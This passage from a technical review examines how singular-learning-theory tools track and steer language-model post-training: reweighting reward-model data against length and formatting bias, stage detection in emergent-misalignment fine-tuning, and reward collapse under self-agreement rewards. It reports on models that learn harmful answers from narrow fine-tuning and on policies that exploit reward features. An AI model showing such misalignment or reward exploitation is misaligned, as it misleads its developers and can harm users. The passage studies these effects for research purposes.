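A small original example shows what the formula does. Suppose there are only two splits and three training pairs, the target is (1, −1), and α = 1:

| Pair | Susceptibility of Easy loss | Susceptibility of Hard loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | 4/3 |
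| B | −2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pair A raises the Easy loss and lowers the Hard loss, so its weight increases. Pair B does the reverse, so its weight decreases. Pair C raises both losses equally, which doesn't help separate them, so its weight stays the same. With α above 3, pair B's weight would be negative.

In the real experiment, 5.3% of the pairs also received negative weights. For these pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value. They describe this as a heuristic, because it multiplies the intended push by e^f, where f is the model's current reward gap. If the model scores the originally chosen answer 2 points higher, the swap pushes 7.4 times as hard as the formula prescribes.

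The intervention was also too strong for the linear theory to be accurate. Under the theory, these settings would lower the Hard loss by about 2, but a model that scores both answers equally has a loss of only 0.69, and the loss cannot go below zero. Wang and colleagues therefore used the theory to find the direction in which to change the weights, and chose the target and strength by trying several combinations.

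### Less style bias at nearly the same overall accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained five models with different random seeds on the original data and on each set of new weights. The table gives mean accuracy in percent. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark for reward models.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
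| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Change in points | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
| Change in points | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

With the three-loss target, the gain on Hard had a standard error of 1.2 points, so it was much larger than the variation between seeds. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The model relied less on style, but it did not get better at judging content, since accuracy on Normal fell slightly.

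The effect varied greatly between subjects. On chat prompts, accuracy on Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and accuracy on Easy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, which removed the gap. On code, neither accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points.

The fifteen-loss target treats the three splits separately in each of five domains: chat, code, maths, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and harmless requests that it should answer. It improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench but lost more on RewardBench 2. One would expect both results if the finer target partly fitted the weights to RM-Bench itself, because RM-Bench's losses define the target and its accuracies measure success. RewardBench 2 is not a fully independent check either, since Wang and colleagues consulted it when they chose the targets. A milder three-loss target, (4, −1, −2) with a smaller α, gained 9.2 points on Hard and lost 0.2 on RewardBench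 2, which is within the standard error.

### Was it only length?

The new weights had a correlation of −0.23 with the difference in word count between the chosen and rejected answers, stronger than with any other surface feature. The weaker correlations with lists and headings nearly disappeared among pairs of similar length, so the intervention did little to counter formatting independently of length.

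Wang and colleagues tested whether a simple length rule would have been enough. They made each pair's weight a linear function of its difference in word count if that difference was within one standard deviation of the average, and set all other weights to 1. In a single training run, the model came to prefer short answers. Accuracy on Hard rose by 30.0 points to 72.0%, but accuracy on Easy fell to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points.

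This baseline is weak because its slope was very steep. Its formula gave a weight of about −1.5 to a pair whose chosen answer was one standard deviation longer than average, so training reversed the pair's label and also gave it extra weight. Wang and colleagues had tuned the patterning target but not the slope, and they acknowledge that a gentler rule might have given a stable trade-off. The comparison rules out one crude length correction, but a tuned one could still match patterning.

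### Comparison with SteerRM

The closest published alternative does not retrain the reward model. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. They wrote 500 pairs of answers that differed only in Markdown formatting, found the ten features that responded most reliably to it, and set them to zero whenever the model scored an answer. Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on Hard rose by 7.3 points on average and accuracy on Easy fell by 5.1. The largest gain on Hard was 10.3 points.

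Wang and colleagues compare their 14.2 points with this figure and with the 13.2 points that SteerRM gained when its features came from RM-Bench samples. They call 13.2 the strongest reported gain, but Sun and colleagues also report larger ones. When Sun and colleagues took features found in one reward model and removed them from others, one model gained 14.2 points on Hard and 0.6 overall. Another gained 28.4 on Hard but lost 6.5 overall.

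These experiments tested the two methods on different reward models, and SteerRM's results do not include Gemma 2 9B. The gain on Hard is also a poor measure by itself, because reversing the bias also raises accuracy on Hard. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference in activity between formatted and plain answers in one model, accuracy on Hard rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but accuracy on Easy fell from 88.9% to 20.8%.

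Estimating the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and each new target requires another full training run. SteerRM needs no training if someone has already published suitable autoencoders for the base model. However, patterning gives every training pair a weight, which researchers can inspect when something goes wrong.

### Tracing a safety regression

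The three-loss target sharply reduced accuracy in one domain of RM-Bench, harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is to answer. When the helpful answer was also the longer or more formatted one, the target reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was chosen over a short refusal. They searched the rejected answers for typical refusal phrases and found 2,112 pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had negative weights. Other pairs with a similar imbalance in length had an average weight of 0.56, so length accounted for about 60% of the difference. Nearly all of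 the 2,112 pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset within Skywork, and had harmless prompts.

They then set the weights of these pairs back to 1, left the others unchanged, and retrained with five seeds. The drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3. The gain on Hard was 14.6 points, about the same as before, and the loss on RewardBench 2 did not change. The weights on these 2,112 pairs, less than 3% of the data, therefore caused about two-thirds of the 44.1-point drop.

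This is the most convincing part of the study, because the diagnosis led to a prediction that could have failed. A further control would reset the same number of other down-weighted pairs, to check whether the recovery depends on the refusals. Wang and colleagues also already knew which domain had suffered and what kind of pair to look for, so they did not find the problem from the weights alone.

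The fifteen-loss target avoided most of this damage without a manual correction, losing 1.7 points in the same category. It also sensibly gave more weight, on average, to pairs from OffsetBias, a part of Skywork built to counter style bias. But it reduced the weight of Magpie Ultra, which makes up 30% of the data and whose examples looked reasonable to Wang and colleagues. Those pairs generally helped on RM-Bench, but they helped more on Easy than on Hard. Down-weighting this useful data may explain part of the loss on RewardBench 2.

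### Reusing the weights on other models

Wang and colleagues also trained three other models with the weights they had computed on Gemma 2 9B. The table gives changes in percentage points from each model's own baseline, averaged over five seeds.

| Model | Target | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Three-loss | −17.7 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fifteen-loss | −9.3 | +8.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
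| Gemma 2 27B | Three-loss | −16.0 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Fifteen-loss | −1.1 | +6.7 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-loss | −2.1 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fifteen-loss | −3.9 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −4.8 |

The three-loss weights worked about as well elsewhere in the Gemma family as on the original model, so developers could compute them on a small model and reuse them on a larger one. On Llama, the gains on Hard were less than twice their standard errors.

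The weak result on Llama suggests that the weights depend partly on how Gemma models learn from these pairs, although the training settings also differed. Llama's baseline had a similar style bias, with 86.2% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard, so the weights should have helped it too if they worked only by correcting an imbalance in the data, such as length. On Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues improved a different reward model by 5.7 points on Hard and lost 4.3 on Easy. Patterning gained more on Hard but also lost more on Easy.

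### Sampler settings and influence functions

Wang and colleagues sampled with RMSPropSGLD, one of the adaptive samplers from the deep linear network benchmark, using a step size of 10⁻⁷, nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000. They ran four chains and kept 100 draws from each, with 30 steps between draws. Even if all 400 draws were independent, two unrelated losses would typically show a correlation of about ±0.05 by chance.

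With this γ, the localizing Gaussian has a radius of 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045 per weight. The fine-tuning run had about 1,160 steps, with a learning rate that decayed from a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁶. With an optimizer such as Adam, those steps could have moved each weight by roughly 0.0012 at most. By this estimate, the sampler moved weakly constrained weights about four times as far as fine-tuning did, so the covariances may not be specific to the solution that training found. They do avoid one problem with LLC estimates, because computing a covariance does not require subtracting the loss at the checkpoint.

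A successful retraining run shows that the covariances contain useful information about the data, even if the sampler did not reach the right posterior. It does not show whether that information has anything to do with singular geometry. Influence functions, an older method, estimate the effect of a training example from the gradients of two losses and the inverse of the Hessian. Elliott and Murfet show that when the Hessian is invertible, the same formula gives the leading term of the susceptibility for any quantity whose gradient at the checkpoint is nonzero. This almost certainly includes the RM-Bench losses, since the model was not trained to minimize them.

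The bracket experiment instead measured the excess training loss around a solution. This excess has zero slope at a minimum, so its susceptibility depends on the higher-order shape of the loss. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the LLC would not respond to changes in the data at leading order.

A neural network's Hessian is generally not invertible, so the equivalence with influence functions is not exact for Gemma. But Wang and colleagues did not include ordinary influence functions as a baseline, so their experiment cannot show that posterior sampling works better than an approximation that needs less compute. They also did not use LLC values or stage boundaries to choose the weights. The experiment's success is evidence that susceptibilities are useful for choosing training data, but it only indirectly supports reading an LLC curve during fine-tuning.

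Wang and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning to train a policy against the corrected reward model, so it is unknown whether the policy would write shorter answers or find another feature to exploit. As a next step, they suggest defining the target on the policy's own behaviour. That would be harder, because patterning assigns one weight to each pair in a fixed dataset, while a policy produces new answers after every update.

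## Observations of stages in the post-training of language models

The reward-model study used posterior samples to choose data, but it did not track the LLC through a training run. Almost nobody has done so for a post-trained language model. Researchers have instead found stage-like changes using other measures, such as adapter weights, internal activity and rewards. Tracking the LLC would be worth the effort only if it revealed a boundary between stages that these measures miss, gave warning before behaviour changed, or identified a component to inspect.

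### The few direct measurements

*'Aha moments' during reinforcement learning*, a hackathon project from July 2025, comes closest to a direct measurement. It tracked the LLC while a model trained on progressively harder algebra tasks with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. According to its short summary, sudden changes in reward reflect peaks in the LLC. The project won third place in a competition run by Apart Research, but the summary does not name the model or report the sampler settings or number of runs, and a search on 4 December 2026 found no fuller report.

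Even if the peaks are real, a change in the tasks could explain them. Moving to harder problems changes both the reward and the loss, so both curves can jump at the same step. A steep slope, where reward tends to change fastest, could also produce a peak if the project used Imai's variance formula. With the standard formula, it would produce a dip.

Timaeus, a non-profit that works on singular learning theory, has uploaded models that would allow a better test. One is Pythia-1B trained with GRPO. Its file name suggests a reward for negative sentiment, groups of four answers and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The collection also includes a fine-tuned Pythia-70M and a Pythia-70M reward model. A search of preprints and the web on 4 December 2026 found no paper that uses these models, but it did not cover Timaeus's own publication list.

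Pythia-1B would suit such a study because Ji and colleagues have already mapped its bracket-matching circuit. Training on a sentiment reward should have little effect on how the model matches brackets. If the refined LLCs of the bracket components changed as much as those of other components, the changes would probably not indicate new structure for sentiment.

Ji and colleagues' November 2026 list of LLC and susceptibility work on large models includes pretrained Pythia models and the 9B reward model, but no language model trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that LLC jumps have so far been tracked only in relatively small networks, with preliminary validation. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues did study stages in reinforcement learning, but in agents that move around a simple simulated grid, not in language models.

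### A disputed transition in emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on the narrow task of writing insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. If this effect appears suddenly during training, a stage detector should be able to find it.

Turner and colleagues (2025) reported such a sudden change in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They supplied five datasets covering insecure code, number sequences, and bad medical, financial and sports advice, and showed that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to misalign a model. At rank 1, the adapter's matrix B is a single column, so its output always lies along one direction. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes, with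 a matching signal in the adapter's weights.

Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and fine-tuned the model in three phases, either risky–safe–risky or safe–risky–safe. Some runs used one rank-1 adapter and others rank-32 adapters throughout the model. To test behaviour, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o mini score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

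For the weights, they used the same measure as Turner and colleagues. If v(t) is an adapter vector at step t, the measure is the cosine of the angle between

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

This measure equals −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns through a right angle and +1 if it reverses. The measure spiked at about step 200 in the first risky phase, but Rao and colleagues saw no link between this spike and the misalignment rate. In later phases, it rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the gradient also spiked at about step 200, a spike they call spurious, and again near steps 700 and 1,400, when they switched the training data.

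They therefore found an event in the weights, but they dispute that it marks the onset of misalignment. Their evidence on this point is limited. The spike they plot comes from a rank-1 run, but the misalignment scores they compare it with come from a rank-32 run. They saved adapters every 5 steps and say they scored every 25th checkpoint, which taken literally means one score every 125 steps, too infrequent to show when a sudden change happened. They also used only one base model.

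The lack of a similar spike in later phases is also weak evidence. Once a rank-1 adapter has learned a misaligned direction B, further training can undo the effect by shrinking B to zero and then growing it in the opposite direction. This path is straight, so the cosine stays at −1 while the behaviour reverses. The cosine can also rise from −1 to about 0 when nothing new is learned. This happens if learning stalls and only gradient noise remains, because successive noisy movements in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. Rao and colleagues left out very small movements, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

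The result on response length is more convincing. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to be enough to realign a misaligned model, and a second round of risky training did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the two sets had matching lengths, the second round did misalign the model. The apparent protection therefore came largely from the difference in length.

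LLC estimates could have the same problem. Longer answers give the weights more tokens to fit, so an LLC computed on each phase's own data could jump at every switch. The gradient spikes at the switches would distort the estimate further. A useful study would estimate the LLC of every checkpoint on one fixed set of answers with matched lengths and check whether any stage boundary still appeared away from the switches.

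The scoring rule can also make a gradual change look sudden, an objection that Schaeffer and colleagues raised in 2023 about other abilities of language models. Suppose alignment scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, and their mean falls steadily:

| Mean score | Share of answers below 30 |
|---|---|
| 75 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 2% |
| 45 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |

The mean falls by the same amount each time, but the misalignment rate seems to take off at the end.

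Fine-tuned models may become misaligned only after they have learned most of their task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code for 40 steps and saved a checkpoint every 5 steps. Seven combinations of model and seed became misaligned. On average, they had learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

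Task performance had thus nearly levelled off when the wider behaviour changed. Similarly, in the late stages of the small regression transformer, the LLC fell noticeably while the loss hardly moved. If the LLC curve changed direction before the first misaligned answers, developers could use it to stop training in time. Testing this would require more than eight checkpoints per run and a range of models, including some that become misaligned and some that do not.

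An explanation based on free energy would also need at least two solutions to compare. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach alternative minima by changing the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs with better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. An aligned solution with the same loss may still exist, but it was not easy to reach with the schedules they tried.

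Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict its alignment scores afterwards. An LLC estimate made during training would be a useful warning only if it predicted those scores better.

### Representation geometry from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

The clearest contrast between post-training methods comes from the internal activity of a model and not from its weights. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, fed models 15,000 sequences of web text and recorded the last layer's vector for the final token of each. They then measured how evenly these vectors spread over the available directions. If p_i is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

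exp( −Σ p_i log p_i )

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

In pretraining, the effective rank of OLMo-2 and Pythia models fell quickly, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell again, while the loss went down almost steadily. Near the end of the growth, the models' predictions matched the frequencies of short word sequences most closely. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the second fall.

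For post-training, Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides whether an answer is correct:

| Training step | Effective rank | Related finding on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Rises | Better fit to similar data, worse fit to different data |
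| DPO | Rises | None tested separately |
| RLVR | Falls | Better with 16 attempts per problem, worse with 256 |

The behavioural evidence for fine-tuning is indirect. Li and colleagues took OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them on the same dialogue data. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached a lower loss on that data but a higher loss on another instruction dataset. The experiment compares starting points with different effective ranks, but does not track how rank and behaviour change together during a single fine-tuning run.

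On AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems, 2,400 steps of RLVR raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts but lowered the chance of doing so in 256. Both can happen when training makes a model better at some problems and worse at others. In an invented example, a model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts before training. After training, it solves one in 50% of attempts and the other in 0.1%. Its average chance of success within 16 attempts rises from 28% to 51%, but within 256 attempts it falls from 99% to 61%.

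Li and colleagues used the same web text at every checkpoint, so a change of test data cannot explain why the rank stops rising and starts to fall. An LLC computed on each method's own loss would lack this advantage. But the reversal comes where the developers switched from DPO to RLVR, and the rank moves in only one direction within each step of the training recipe. The rank therefore reveals no boundaries beyond those already in the recipe. An LLC curve would add information if it showed, for example, when during RLVR the model starts to lose its rarer solutions, or in which layers this happens.

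The effective rank is also no substitute for the LLC, because it can change while the network computes the same function. For example, two directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 2. Stretching the first direction tenfold and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves the output unchanged, as long as no normalization comes in between. The effective rank drops to 1.06, but the exact LLC does not change. A fall in effective rank therefore does not imply a simpler solution in the sense of singular learning theory. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

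Changes in small models may not carry over to larger ones. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), GRPO without an anchor to the reference model removed most of the average component from a small transformer's query representation within 300 steps, but Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept this component under similar training. Stages found in small networks trained with reinforcement learning therefore still need to be tested in language models.

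### The shape of a reward curve

Developers who use GRPO usually watch the average reward, whose curve often seems to have phases. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the answers with positive values more likely. If all eight earn the same reward, those rewards provide no training signal.

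Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, derive the shape of the reward curve from the training settings. They assume that a single number, the policy's expected reward p, is enough to predict how p will change next. If e is the difference between p and its final value, then e behaves like a weight on a spring:

mass · e″ + damping · e′ + stiffness · e = noise

The primes stand for rates of change over training. The mass comes mainly from momentum, the part of each update that the optimizer carries over to the next. A delay between sampling answers and learning from them adds mass and reduces damping. Larger groups of answers reduce the noise but do not change the average path.

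With strong damping and a start from rest, the reward rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off. Ghosh and colleagues fitted a curve with these three phases to training rewards from three models, each with two group sizes, and obtained R² values of at least 0.91. An earlier formula, a single exponential, could not reproduce the slow start.

In this model, the same equation with the same coefficients holds throughout, so the phases can occur without any change in how the network solves problems. With a momentum of 0.9, no delay and a main rise that takes about 100 steps, the reward climbs fastest at around step 26. The curve bends there because momentum makes the optimizer speed up gradually.

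The choice of time scale can create further bends. If the reward follows the single exponential 1 − e^(−t/100), its slope against the logarithm of training time is about 0.01 at step 1, 0.37 at step 100 and 0.015 at step 600. Someone applying the boundary rule of Hoogland and colleagues could therefore identify a stage between two plateaus. An LLC estimate that only followed the reward would show the same stage and add no information.

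However, a good fit does not prove that the mechanism stayed the same. If a model learned each of 1,000 problems abruptly but at different times, its average reward could still rise smoothly. Computing the LLC separately for each kind of problem might reveal such changes, although the accuracy on each kind might reveal them first.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), GRPO quickly raised accuracy to the baseline level after supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of data, while the answers became longer. Slower gains followed. The paper hypothesizes that the model draws on solutions already in the fine-tuning data during the fast phase and goes beyond them in the later phase. One could test this by comparing data-refined LLCs on answers that resemble the fine-tuning data with those on answers that do not. The hypothesis would gain support if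 the two LLC curves separated near the end of the fast phase, and if removing the components involved then harmed only the later gains.

Ghosh and colleagues propose monitoring several warning signs that take less compute to measure: the gap between training and test performance, the share of groups without a signal, the concentration of the policy on a few answers, and instability in the training dynamics. Their theory predicts instability once the product of stiffness, learning rate and the number of steps between refreshes of the sampling policy exceeds 1 minus the momentum. So far they have confirmed this threshold only in a simple choice problem that meets their assumption exactly. Crossing it would abruptly change the course of training, but the cause would be the optimizer settings, not a new mechanism inside the network.

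### Collapse behind a rising reward

A reward curve can also fail to show an important change. Some developers train models without known answers by rewarding them for agreeing with the majority of their own samples. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes runs in which this reward reaches its maximum while accuracy falls to chance, because the network gives the same answer to every question. A bonus for keeping the overall mix of answers balanced does not always prevent collapse, because the network can collapse in another way that is equally unrelated to the task.

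*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) provides stronger evidence that a collapse can be a separate regime. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions, each with ten options, so that the probability of every answer could be computed exactly. Starting from a collapsed model, the experiment slowly increased the coefficient of an exploration bonus. With a reward for agreement between answers, theory predicted that the collapsed state would become unstable at a coefficient of 0.2431, a point called a fold. In four seeds, the model escaped the collapsed state at that value or within one evaluation of it. In runs with a fixed coefficient, the model escaped at lower values, possibly because the questions shared one adapter.

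With a majority-vote reward, the outcome also depended on the starting point. In one version of the training, with groups of 16 or 64 answers, a model that started collapsed stayed collapsed at settings where a model that started with varied answers did not collapse. Training from both starting points at the same settings can establish this dependence, which a bend in a curve cannot do.

An LLC estimate might in principle show that a fold is approaching. If training follows a fixed loss, the loss flattens in one direction as the fold approaches, until the minimum disappears. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a fall in curvature from 1 to 0.01 would reduce that direction's contribution to the estimate from 0.45 to 0.045. However, the exact LLC would not change before the fold, and an ordinary curvature measure could detect the same flattening.

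Majority voting makes even this uncertain, because the rewarded answer depends on the policy, so there may be no fixed loss to measure. The change of about 0.4 would also be hard to detect in an estimate that covers a whole model. A developer can detect this type of collapse more easily by checking how often the model gives the same answer to different questions.
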